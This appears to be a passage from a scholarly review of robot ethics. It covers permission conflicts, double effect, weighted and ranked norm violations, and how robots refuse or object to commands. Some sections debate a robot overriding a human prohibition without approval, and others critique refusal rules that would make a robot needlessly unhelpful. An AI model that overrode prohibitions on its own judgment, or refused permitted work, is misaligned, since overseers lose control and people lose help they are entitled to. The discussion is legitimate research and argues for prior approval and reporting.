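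Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot might use "ought implies can" to resolve the conflict. Under this principle, the robot has a duty to get permission only if it can get it. Nobody answers, so it can't, and it may therefore drop the duty. They add that it can then also drop line 1, the ban on giving the drug without permission, and record this reasoning for the supervisor.

The first step is sound if one accepts that "ought implies can", since nobody can blame the robot for failing to reach a supervisor who can't be reached. The second step doesn't follow. The robot can easily obey the ban by not giving the drug, so the principle gives no reason to lift it. A learner driver who can't take the test because the test centre has closed has no duty to take it that day, but still may not drive alone.

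The second step works only if the ban's sole purpose is to make the robot ask. That might be true of a rule about borrowing a colleague's stapler, but it's much less plausible for medication, where the supervisor may know something the robot doesn't, such as a new prescription from another doctor. If the ban exists to let a better-informed person catch mistakes, it matters just as much when that person can't be reached.

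Applying the principle directly to the conflict between lines 5 and 6 doesn't help either. It implies that the robot can't have both duties, but doesn't determine which one it has. The robot could equally well conclude that it has no duty to relieve the pain, since it can't do so without breaking the ban. The argument also doesn't depend on how severe the pain is, so it would justify giving the drug for a mild headache as readily as for agony. And a robot that had carelessly let its own radio fail could use the same argument to excuse itself.

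A duty can be overridden and still exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with Plato's example of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. Returning the weapon would be wrong, but the duty to repay debts still matters. Likewise, the Action Manager keeps an action in the forbidden set even when it performs that action under an override. To decide whether to override, the robot has to compare the two wrongs.

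### What an ethical reasoner computes

The Action Manager consults its ethical reasoner once it has found no permitted alternative, but Scheutz and Malle say little about how the reasoner reaches its answer. Deontic logic alone is a poor basis for that answer because it doesn't distinguish an intended result from a side effect. Scheutz and Malle mention a widely accepted principle that if A necessarily brings about B, then a duty to do A implies a duty to bring about B. By that principle, a nurse who ought to give an injection also has a duty to cause the pain of the needle.

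Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library that includes this difference. HERA is short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", and a designer has to give it four things:

- the available actions, including doing nothing
- the possible consequences, each with a formula for what brings it about
- a whole number for how good or bad each action and consequence is, called its utility
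- what the agent intends by each action

The library then checks whether an action satisfies a chosen ethical principle. Lindner and his co-authors don't discuss the bedside case, but it can be described in their format. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bypassing the supervisor has a utility of −3, severe pain −5 and relief from it +5, and that the robot intends only the relief.

HERA's utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has consequences with a higher total utility. Giving the drug scores $5 - 3 = 2$ and doing nothing scores −5, so the robot must give the drug.

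The principle of double effect, which philosophers use to explain why people accept harm as a side effect but not as a means, has five conditions. The fourth uses a test of causation in which X is a cause of Y if both happen and Y would not have happened without X. The table applies the conditions to giving the drug in two versions of the model. In the first, bypassing the supervisor is a bad consequence of the act. In the second, giving a drug without permission is bad in itself, so the −3 is assigned to the action.

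| Condition | Breach as a consequence | Breach in the act itself |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | Met (0) | Not met (−3) |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Met | Met |
| The agent intends something good | Met | Met |
| Nothing bad is a means to the good | Met | Met |
| The direct consequences are good on balance | Met (5 − 3 = 2) | Met (5) |
| Verdict on giving the drug | Permitted | Forbidden |

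The two principles agree in the first version, but in the second the utilitarian principle still requires the drug while double effect forbids it. The facts are the same in both versions, so the verdict under double effect depends on where the designer entered the −3, a choice made before the robot starts to reason. A designer who thinks rules about permission matter only for their results will choose the first version, while one who thinks breaking such a rule is wrong in itself will choose the second.

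The second version also has the odd effect that the utilitarian principle, which adds up only consequences, no longer counts the breach. If the pain were mild, with −1 for the pain and +1 for relief, the robot would withhold the drug under both principles in the first version. In the second, the utilitarian principle would lead it to ignore the supervisor and give the drug for a slight ache.

When a wrong is the means to a good outcome, double effect can forbid what the utilitarian principle permits, regardless of where the designer enters the bad value. In one of HERA's examples, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The utilitarian principle permits the lie, but double effect forbids it. If lying is bad in itself, the first condition fails. If only Mr Smith's false belief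 is bad, the fourth condition fails, because that belief is what gets him to exercise.

In the bedside case, bypassing the supervisor contributes nothing to the relief, since the drug would work just as well with permission. If the medicine cupboard opened only after someone logged an approval, and the robot had to log a false one, the false entry would be a means to the relief, and the plan would be impermissible under double effect.

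*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) sets out a stricter version, whose first condition is that the action is not forbidden. A reasoner with that condition would be useless to the Action Manager if both used the same list of forbidden actions, because the Action Manager submits only actions on that list and the reasoner would reject them all.

HERA also has a Pareto principle, which rules out an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. At the bedside it permits both options, because each avoids something bad that the other causes. Lindner and his co-authors see such differences as a reason to give a robot several principles. More people are likely to accept an action the principles agree on, and when the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask a human. That is sensible advice when a human is available. At the bedside the robot can ask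 the patient, but the patient's view is already clear.

The robot may also be unsure how good or bad outcomes are. HERA then keeps several models with different utilities and changes their probabilities as people praise or condemn what happens. In a deliberately absurd test, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is good or bad, and starts with equal belief in all four combinations. After it sees somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a death, its belief that baking is permissible reaches 0.8 under the utilitarian principle, but its belief that killing is permissible is still 0.2. A robot that learned its values this way would need a lot of evidence, or some fixed prohibitions, before anyone let it act on them.

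The main practical limitation is that people have to build each model by hand. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the judgement from single actions to whole plans, which a robot needs because even giving a drug takes several steps. But the examples in the 2017 work are three textbook dilemmas with known outcomes. A real robot usually has to choose when the outcome is uncertain and a wrong may continue for some time.

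### Putting a price on suspending a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz designed their method for such cases. Their simulated robot vacuum cleaner has four norms, each a formula in temporal logic with a weight for its importance:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Always keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are talking | 5 |
| Never get damaged | 200 |
| Never injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

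The obvious approach is to look for the policy with the highest probability of keeping every norm. It fails as soon as that probability is zero. The robot can't keep the rooms clean at every moment, because the person keeps making a mess and the robot sometimes has to recharge. Every policy then has the same probability of success, including one that never cleans anything. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend a norm for a while, at a price. The method has six steps:

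1. **Translate each norm into an automaton.** This is a small machine that reads which facts are true at each step and moves between a few states accordingly. For "no medication until permission", the states could be "still waiting", "permission received" and "violated". The automaton remembers just enough of the past to determine whether the robot is keeping the norm.
2. **Add a choice between keeping and suspending.** At every step, the robot chooses one or the other for each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton moves as usual and the cost is zero. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as if that step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight.
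3. **Combine the automata with the model of the task.** The result is a larger Markov decision process. Each of its states contains a state of the world and a state of every automaton, and each of its actions contains a physical action and a decision to keep or suspend each norm.
4. **Find where the robot can safely end up.** A program looks for groups of states in which the robot can remain for ever while satisfying all the automata, apart from the steps it has paid to skip.
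5. **Compute the cheapest policy.** The program repeatedly updates the expected cost of each state from the costs of the states that can follow it, until the numbers settle. The best policy has the lowest expected total.
6. **Reinterpret the past while acting.** After each step, the robot reconsiders which norms it should count as having suspended earlier, given what has happened since. It then continues from the cheapest interpretation.

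The total cost of a course of events is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, W_t$$

where $W_t$ is the sum of the weights of the norms the robot suspends at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes each later step count slightly less than the one before. Without it, any violation that went on for ever would have an infinite cost, and the robot couldn't compare two of them.

In a simple scenario, vacuuming a puddle in one room would damage the robot, but the puddle will dry by itself in three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm for those three steps, which carries a penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.97$. Vacuuming carries a penalty of at least 200. The robot therefore waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if the person makes a mess there.

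### Broken glass, with and without a warning

The next scenario is the one with the broken glass. Vacuuming the glass takes one step and damages the robot, so it costs 200. If the robot leaves the glass for even a single step, it pays 1 for the dirty floor and runs the 12.5 percent risk that the person walks in:

$$1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$$

This is only a lower limit, because leaving the glass for longer costs more. The robot therefore vacuums it up and accepts the damage.

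Kasenberg and Scheutz then give the robot the ability to warn the person, who can afterwards enter the room without getting hurt. But the person is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and the probability that the call is still going on by then is 0.8. If the robot interrupts the call and never removes the glass, it pays once for the interruption and for ever for the dirty floor:

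$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96$$

That is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is. If the robot instead waited for the call to end, and the person had a 12.5 percent chance of walking into the glass before it spoke, that risk alone would add about 5,000.

The second choice is much more sensitive to the exact weights than the first. If the cleaning norm had a weight of 3 instead of 1, leaving the glass would carry a penalty of $3.96 + 300 = 303.96$, so the robot would vacuum it up for a penalty of 200. Any weight above about 1.96 has the same effect. The four norms keep the same order at either weight, with cleaning last, so a designer who had ranked them carefully could easily have picked either number.

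### How much depends on the numbers

Although the method assumes exact probabilities, a rough estimate would have been enough in both scenarios because the norms' weights are so far apart. In the scenario without a warning, vacuuming at once has the lower expected penalty as long as the chance of the person walking in is above about 0.5 percent per step, so the robot would make the same choice even if the estimate of 12.5 percent were 25 times too high. In the scenario with the phone call, even certainty that the call is still going on would add only one point to the total. A rough estimate might not be enough for two norms of similar importance.

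The designer sets the weights, although a robot could in principle infer them from people's behaviour. A single weight also serves several purposes, so its effect is hard to guess from the list of weights. A weight of 1 for cleaning seems trivial beside 200 for damage, but the robot incurs it at every step, so the total penalty for a permanently dirty floor is half the penalty for damage.

Discounting causes further problems. With $\gamma = 0.995$ instead of 0.99, a permanently dirty floor would count for 200 instead of 100, and the robot would again vacuum up the glass. An injury to the person about 530 steps from now also counts for less than damage to the robot now, because $40{,}000 \times 0.99^{530}$ is below 200. It's hard to see why an injury should matter less because it happens later. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting debatable and consider two alternatives. Planning only up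 to a fixed horizon is just as short-sighted, and averaging violations over an endless future gives temporary ones no weight.

The result also depends on which options and people the model contains. It includes no visitor who hasn't heard the warning, and the robot can't ask the person to sweep up the glass after the call, though most people would probably want it to.

Computing the policy also soon becomes impractical, because the time and memory needed grow exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give $2^4 = 16$ combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and 20 give more than a million, before counting the states of the automata. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest first working out which norms are likely to be relevant, but recognising those norms is itself difficult.

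Engesser and Ciabattoni also minimise the total weight of violated norms, but for a single decision rather than a policy over time. Under certain conditions, a program can quickly translate their problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which some constraints must hold and the total weight of any others that are broken should be as low as possible. Good solvers already exist, though hard instances can still take very long. The conditions for the translation are demanding, because each norm has to depend on what the agent believes and those beliefs have to be correct.

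They also handle uncertainty differently, by assuming the worst outcome for each option. In their example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind a self-driving car. The car should move to the right, a norm with a weight of 1, but must not do so if a cyclist is there, a norm with a weight of 2. It is uncertain whether there is a cyclist. Moving could violate the norm with a weight of 2, while staying violates the one with a weight of 1, so the car stays, even if the lane is clear.

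With the same weights, a method that multiplied each violation's weight by its probability would move the car unless the chance of a cyclist was above 50 percent. This alarming result suggests that 2 is far too low a weight for hitting somebody. Assuming the worst is safer when the weights are badly chosen, but it treats a cyclist who is almost certainly absent like one who is probably there. A bedside robot that assumed the worst would withhold the drug if it couldn't completely rule out an allergy and gave more weight to harming the patient than to leaving them in pain.

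### Strict bans and weighed norms

A designer can avoid some of these numbers by making a norm strict instead of having the robot weigh it. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) compares both ways of treating a single norm. In the simulation, a robot patrols the edge of a warehouse divided into square cells and should not enter a cell that a person occupies. The weighed version adds a penalty to each occupied cell, while the strict version removes those cells from the map.

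The robot that weighs the norm against its task goes around people in an easy scenario if the penalty for entering their space is above 4. In a harder scenario, where the detour is longer, the penalty has to be above 8. A robot with a penalty of 5 therefore keeps out of people's space in one part of the warehouse but not in another. Jones and Wray consider this reasonable for a courtesy, which shouldn't require a very long detour. It would be less reasonable for a moral norm, because wronging someone is just as serious when avoiding it is inconvenient.

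The strict robot needs 30 moves for its patrol in the harder scenario, so with a limit of 29 it finds no acceptable route and stays where it is. For such failures, Jones and Wray add a procedure that lets the robot plan again with permission to disturb one person, while the ban still applies to everybody else. They add the opposite correction to the weighed version. If the robot plans to walk through somebody although it has moves to spare, and the penalty for doing so is 4 or less, it raises the penalty to 5 and plans again.

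These are the results for the harder scenario. The number of decisions is a measure of how much computation the robot needed:

| Treatment of the norm | Decisions | Avoided people | Completed patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,639 | Yes, by not moving | No |
| Weighed, cost 5 | 1,448 | No | Yes |
| Weighed, cost 9 | 14,654 | No | Yes |
| Strict, relaxed by one person | 3,913 | No | Yes |

Relaxing the ban took about a quarter of the computation needed with a high penalty on violations, and it limits the damage to one person. It works because the violations are easy to count and nobody minds them much. Jones and Wray assume that the patrol matters more than the courtesy, and somebody has to make that judgement for every pair of norm and task. The same procedure could lead a robot to relax a ban on entering an operating theatre because it was late with the laundry.

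With several norms, the strict approach becomes a ranking, or lexicographic order. The robot compares its options by the most important norm and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, prefer this for self-driving cars because weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret. The usual method is slow because the planner has to solve a separate problem for each norm in turn. Halder and colleagues instead round the violation of each norm to one of a limited number of levels and write the levels one after another as a single number, with the most important norm first. The best plan has the smallest number, and an ordinary solver can find it.

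If the norms were ranked, the robot in the phone call scenario would give the warning and leave the glass, whatever the weight of cleaning. Vacuuming and warning both prevent the injury, only vacuuming damages the robot, and the norm against damage ranks above the other two norms. But a ranking works badly when risks are small. If every movement of the robot had a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring somebody, the norm against injury would always override cleaning, and the robot would never move. Rounding helps because it makes very small differences count as ties.

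A ranking also ignores severity unless the designer builds it in. If permission ranks above pain relief, the bedside robot withholds medication until it has permission, however severe the pain. With the order reversed, it medicates even mild pain without permission. The designer could instead rank relief of severe pain above permission, and permission above relief of mild pain. A human carer would probably do something similar, but the robot would need a threshold between mild and severe pain.

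Learning to follow a ranking of norms is hard for a robot even when the ranking is clear. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small simulated dilemmas, most of them variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Each norm has a unique rank, and the scoring converts the ranks into weights so far apart (200 and 1 when there are two norms) that a lower norm hardly ever matters.

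The researchers trained agents by several methods. The simplest, which subtracts a penalty for moral violations from the reward, came first in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking that they report, with scores between 0.786 and 0.996 out of 1. A method that instead sets a limit on violations scored between 0.470 and 0.906. However, the score of 0.996 is weak evidence of moral skill, because an agent that acted at random scored 0.955 in the same scenario. The ranking there gives most of the weight to not harming people directly, for example by pushing them in front of the trolley, and an agent acting at random presumably seldom does that.

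Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking can't represent a dilemma between two norms of equal force. Kasenberg and Scheutz outline an approach that could, by combining strict priorities between classes of norms with weights within each class, but they implemented only the weights. This combination seems the most promising of these options because it would let a designer state that no amount of dirt justifies an injury, without expressing this as a ratio of 40,000 to 1.

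### Overriding a prohibition without approval

Whichever method it uses, the robot will sometimes conclude that it should do something a human has forbidden. That conclusion does not settle whether the robot may act without asking anyone.

One argument for letting a robot override a prohibition is that waiting is also a choice. A robot that never overrides one will let the patient suffer every time the connection fails, and the need to override arises mainly when nobody is there to approve it. Bello and Bridewell (2017) argue more broadly, in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, that an agent can't be responsible for its actions unless it holds its norms explicitly and can choose to act against them. On this view, a robot that can't override anything is only a tool, and the people who wrote its rules are entirely responsible for what it does.

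Bello and Bridewell describe a kind of agency that robots might one day have, which isn't a reason to let present robots exercise it with patients. Their example also suggests looking harder for an alternative first. A hungry man who has forgotten his wallet could ask to pay later instead of stealing a sandwich or going without. Similarly, the bedside robot could try a neighbour's telephone or another clinician before it considers an override.

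The objections mostly concern what the robot doesn't know. It believes the drug is harmless, but a visitor may have given the patient a dose an hour ago. A human carer can make the same mistake, but robots with the same software would make it in every home where the same conditions arose. People could also exploit the exception. A patient dependent on painkillers could get a dose by unplugging the router and pretending to be in pain. The prohibition exists partly to prevent such mistakes and abuse, which an ethical reasoner can't detect if the robot lacks the relevant information.

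Susan and Michael Anderson, replying to critics in Poulsen and colleagues, propose a more cautious response when a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the doctor has told the robot to contact her when the patient drinks heavily, they say, it should do so instead of serving the wine. This works well because the patient loses little by waiting, but it gives no guidance for a patient in agony whose doctor can't be reached.

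The choice therefore depends largely on how much harm waiting would do and whether the action can be undone. Entering a room despite a "Do Not Disturb" sign because the person inside may have collapsed is at worst embarrassing, while waiting could be fatal, so a robot should probably be free to override the sign. Giving someone a strong drug for pain can't be undone, and an hour of pain, though terrible, usually does no lasting harm. The robot would need to be very confident in its facts before giving the drug, and nobody has shown that such confidence would be justified.

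For medication, a better solution is an exception that a doctor has approved in advance, such as the ten-minute rule. The robot should also have to ask the patient about other doses first and report what it did as soon as the connection returns. Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights can represent reporting as a duty that applies only after a violation, because giving the drug and concealing it always carries a higher penalty than giving it and reporting it. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a simulated care robot that notices a resident has not taken a medicine can either alert a care worker at once or log the incident for a review held several times a week. A log may be enough for a missed vitamin tablet, but a robot that has given an unapproved painkiller should send an alert so that somebody learns of it quickly.

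Advance approval doesn't cover conflicts that nobody foresaw, which were Scheutz's reason for wanting a moral reasoner. For those conflicts, a designer still has to choose between a robot that sometimes wrongly does nothing and one that sometimes wrongly acts. None of the methods described here has been tried with real patients, so there are no figures for how often either error would happen. The calculations also can't determine which error people would forgive more easily.

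## Refusing instructions and objecting to a partner's violations

Many of the wrongs a robot could commit would begin with an instruction from a person. If the robot recognises that the instruction is wrong before it acts, it can prevent the wrong by refusing. Explaining why also helps to clear up misunderstandings, because the person can then change the request. But people draw conclusions from how a robot answers, so its wording matters as well as its decision.

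### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, distinguish understanding a request from accepting it. A robot may understand that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request and still have good reason to turn it down. They list five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it. In their demonstration, a small Nao robot stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. For this command, the conditions work out roughly as follows:

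1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it? Yes, it has a script for moving one metre ahead.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it, both now and normally? Yes, its legs work.
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now? Yes, it has nothing more urgent to do.
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this for this speaker? Yes, the speaker is its superior, and walking isn't a goal that only an administrator may set.
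5. Normative permissibility: would it violate a norm? Yes, because the robot could fall and come to harm, so the command fails here.

A single rule combines the last two conditions. If $\alpha$ is the robot and $\varphi$ is the goal, then

$$\text{obl}(\alpha, \varphi) \wedge \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha, \neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha, \varphi)$$

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. In the demonstration, the robot has that permission whenever the goal might harm any agent, including the robot itself, and it always uses it. A robot with only this rule would refuse an order to pull a child back from the edge if the robot itself might fall. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this reverses the order of two of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics,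 which put obedience above self-preservation. The rule also makes the robot unhelpful to anyone it has no duty to obey. It would refuse to bring a visitor a glass of water unless some role obliged it to.

The software uses a different order from the list. It checks whether the robot knows how to carry out the command, then checks role and permissibility together, and discovers a physical obstacle only when the action fails. When the person first says "Walk forward", the robot has no information about the edge, so the command passes the permissibility check. The walking script then switches on the sonar sensors and fails, and the robot replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." It has now stored that there is no support, so when the person repeats the command, the permissibility check fails and the robot answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person says, "I will catch you",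 which the robot treats as an exception to its rule about edges, and it walks when it is next given the command.

A robot should be able to drop an objection when the facts change, but Briggs and Scheutz's robot accepts a person's promise to catch it without checking whether the person is close enough to do so. Baxter made a similar mistake when it accepted Jake's false claim to own the red object. Briggs and Scheutz also filmed their robot refusing instructions because of an obstacle and because the speaker lacked the necessary authority. They present their work as a proof of concept, and they hand-coded how the robot selects explanations for each type of failure.

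A robot can do wrong while carrying out a harmless command. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) describe a contractor who asks for one more plank for the floor and a robot that responds by ripping a board off the neighbour's fence. The robot therefore has to check its plan as well as the command. Briggs and colleagues add that if the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have inferred that it had consent. That seems too generous, since the contractor can't consent for the neighbour. The robot would need some reason to believe that the neighbour had agreed.

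### Which reason to give

A robot can have several reasons to refuse the same command. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues imagine that Alice asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess the password to his computer. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are also too weak to carry the backpack. Alice may conclude that a stronger robot would help her if the robot mentions only its weak arms, and she may overestimate its strength if it says only that helping would be wrong.

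They investigated what people prefer in an online experiment with 97 Americans, which they published in 2025. In the videos, a person tells a Nao robot to do something with a cup to someone who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which varies how wrong the command is. The robot has to push it onto the sleeper, drop it on her or throw it at her, which varies the difficulty. The robot puts its chance of failure at 10, 50 or 100 percent respectively. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations, watched four possible refusals for each, and picked the best one:

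| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The norm only | 132 | 45 |
| The norm and the robot's ability | 126 | 43 |
| No reason | 20 | 7 |
| The robot's ability only | 13 | 4 |

People wanted the robot to mention the norm when refusing in 89 percent of cases. This hardly varied with how wrong or difficult the command was, and at every level they chose such a refusal between 84 and 90 times out of 97. They were split on whether the robot should also mention its ability. One participant objected that the robot's skill at throwing shouldn't decide whether it throws liquid at people. Others thought that mentioning ability would discourage the person from asking again, or would be useful for harmless requests.

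A robot that checked Briggs and Scheutz's conditions in order and reported the first failure would often give the least popular answer. It would tell Alice about its arms and never mention Bob. Their software avoids this mistake because it checks permissibility before it attempts the action. But it checks knowledge first, so a robot told to pick a neighbour's lock would reply that it doesn't know how. It would be better to check permissibility even after another condition has failed, and then decide what to say. The robot can often do this without a script for the action, since it can recognise that the door belongs to somebody else even if it doesn't know how to pick the lock.

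The experiment supports mentioning the norm more strongly than it supports leaving out the robot's ability. Participants had already read what the robot could and couldn't do, so they had little need to hear it again. They also thought all the commands were fairly wrong. Even the commands involving the empty cup scored 4.7 on a scale from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (very wrong), so the results may not apply to trivial violations.

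### Questions that sound like consent

A robot that asks a clarifying question before deciding whether to comply can also seem willing to carry out an immoral instruction. Suppose someone tells it to punch Sean, and it asks whether they mean Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. People normally ask "which one?" because they need the answer to go ahead, so the question suggests that the robot is willing to punch at least one of them. If the person answers "Sean Bailey" and the robot refuses, it still hasn't ruled out punching Sean McColl.

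This example comes from *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), which traces the problem to the way dialogue systems work. For efficiency, these systems ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before they have worked out what the speaker wants. The robot is not yet considering an action, so its moral reasoning has nothing to check. At the time, this was true even of DIARC, which had a moral reasoning component.

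Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) tested how such a question affects listeners in an earlier experiment, *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*. They asked 47 people to imagine a robot in front of two important laboratory computers and to rate how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Participants then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Afterwards, their average rating rose from 2.4 to 3.8, and their estimate of how permissible the robot would consider it rose from 3.1 to 4.6. The experiment had no comparison group, so merely thinking about permissibility twice might have changed the answers.

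Jackson and Williams added a comparison group and used videos of a real robot, a humanoid called Pepper. All 58 participants first rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over a computer. Half then watched a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and the other half watched the person tell it to inspect "the computer". In both videos, Pepper asked which computer the person meant. All participants then repeated the ratings.

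The ratings rose much more in the group that heard about knocking over a computer. The difference between the groups was about 1.03 standard deviations (95 percent credible interval 0.49 to 1.60) for participants' own view of whether the act was permissible, and 1.04 (0.45 to 1.61) for what they thought Pepper believed. These effects are large, but 29 people per group are too few to estimate their size precisely.

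The second result is good evidence that listeners misjudged the robot, but the first is harder to interpret. The comparison group never heard anyone ask for a computer to be knocked over, so the person's request may have caused some or all of the change. A third group that heard the same request followed by a refusal would have helped separate the two causes. Jackson and Williams also acknowledge that participants may have inferred that these computers weren't important. In that case, they still believed in the norm against damaging valuable equipment but no longer thought it applied. The experiment also measured only ratings given immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show that anyone would behave differently.

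Even so, robots should avoid such questions, and that seems fairly simple to do. Before asking, the robot could check every possible meaning of the command against its norms. If no meaning is permissible, it refuses, for example by saying that it can't damage laboratory equipment. If only some meanings are permissible, it asks only about those.

### How strongly to object

A robot can refuse gently or harshly. In an experiment by Briggs and colleagues, 58 people watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two people the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper either mildly asks whether the player is sure about the request or gives a rebuke such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

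Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint, and they liked the robot clearly less after hearing it. They thought the mild question was not harsh enough for the wallet, but the evidence was weaker, and the robot's likeability didn't clearly fall. Briggs and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot in doubt should err on the side of mildness. Participants found the act equally permissible whichever reply Pepper gave. Both replies expressed disapproval, so this result fits the idea that "which one?" does damage by implying willingness.

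Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, try to turn this matching of response to offence into a formula. They draw on politeness theory, in which "face" is the public image a person wants to protect. Criticism threatens a person's face, and more so in front of others. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a reply is

$$U = \sum_i \big(|S_a - S_i| - |S_a - S_c|\big) - \sum_i I_i F$$

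The sums run over everyone who hears the reply, including the offender. $S_a$ is how serious the violation really is, $S_i$ is how serious listener $i$ thinks it is, and $S_c$ is how serious the reply makes it sound. The first sum is therefore the moral benefit of correcting people's views. $F$ is the threat to the offender's face, and $I_i$ is how much the offender cares about looking good to listener $i$.

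This calculation uses invented numbers. The hint has a seriousness of 3 and the wallet has a seriousness of 8. The offender and one bystander are listening, and both underestimate the seriousness by 2. The mild question conveys a seriousness of 3 with a face threat of 2, and the rebuke conveys a seriousness of 8 with a face threat of 6. $I_i$ is 0.5 for both listeners.

| Request and reply | Moral benefit | Social cost | Total |
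|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, mild question | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Hint, rebuke | −6 | 6 | −12 |
| Wallet, mild question | −6 | 2 | −8 |
| Wallet, rebuke | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The formula selects the mild question for the hint and the rebuke for the wallet, as the participants did. But the rebuke's total is still negative, so the robot would say nothing about the wallet if the designer gave silence a value of 0 because it threatens nobody's face and changes nobody's views. In reality, people might take silence as approval. The formula also subtracts embarrassment from moral error as if they had the same unit, so somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

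Wen and Williams call their model naive and use it mainly to show what it leaves out. Ten more onlookers add more to an offender's loss of face when there are already two than when there are already 102, but the formula treats both increases as equal. It also has no separate term for the victim, who may welcome the support or resent the robot for speaking on their behalf. And it counts all embarrassment as a harm, although some shame might help the offender improve. Counting shame as a benefit would be risky, since the robot might then look for chances to humiliate people in public.

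Harshness is also only one aspect of wording. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) compared four styles of objection in a laboratory study, and Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, repeated it online with 200 people instead of 31 students. In the videos, one member of a team leaves the room, and the other asks a robot to tamper with payment codes, cheat on the task, join in some bullying or play a prank. Participants rated the replies from 1 to 7, and higher scores are better:

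| Style of objection | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt and direct | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal, with apologies or references to rules | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar, with appeals to belonging to the group | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Vague hints | 4.05 | 5.14 |

People preferred the two direct styles. One participant complained that some replies didn't make clear whether the robot meant yes or no, which is the same danger as with "which one?". Mott and colleagues recommend that robots use only direct language and adjust its harshness to the offence. The results support directness better than they support adjusting harshness, because the blunt style came closest to seeming proportionate whatever the offence. The researchers suspect that their four offences didn't differ enough to show the benefit of adjusting. A reply can be both direct and mild, as in "I'm sorry, but the rules don't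 allow me to give hints."

### Objections that depend on roles

A robot can refuse an instruction by appealing to its role instead of a general norm. According to Hanson and colleagues, earlier experiments compared refusals based on a norm ("it would be a violation") with refusals based on a relationship ("I would not be a good teammate"), and found that people's preferences depend on the context. An appeal to a role may sound less like an accusation, because it concerns the robot's conduct rather than the speaker's character. However, it works only if the role supports the norm, since someone who wants help cheating could reply that a good teammate would help.

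Roles also influence who may criticise whom. Briggs and colleagues point out that if a robot has low standing in the group, a strong rebuke from it may have little effect and may make it lose the standing it has. A person with low standing might face the same problem, but it's not obvious what standing, if any, people think a robot has.

Mott and Williams (2023) asked 40 people to imagine their first day as a "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team of humans and robots. Participants judged how robots should respond when a colleague made sexist remarks, and explained their answers in their own words. Mott (2024) reports these answers at length in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*. Participants largely agreed that a good response should teach the offender something. They disliked insults because they end the conversation, and apologies from the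 robot because they shift the blame away from the offender. A 31-year-old man added that although the robot can't be hurt, its apology would imply to the women on the team that the remark was acceptable. A few participants would accept a harsh reply if the offender was beyond teaching or if someone needed protection.

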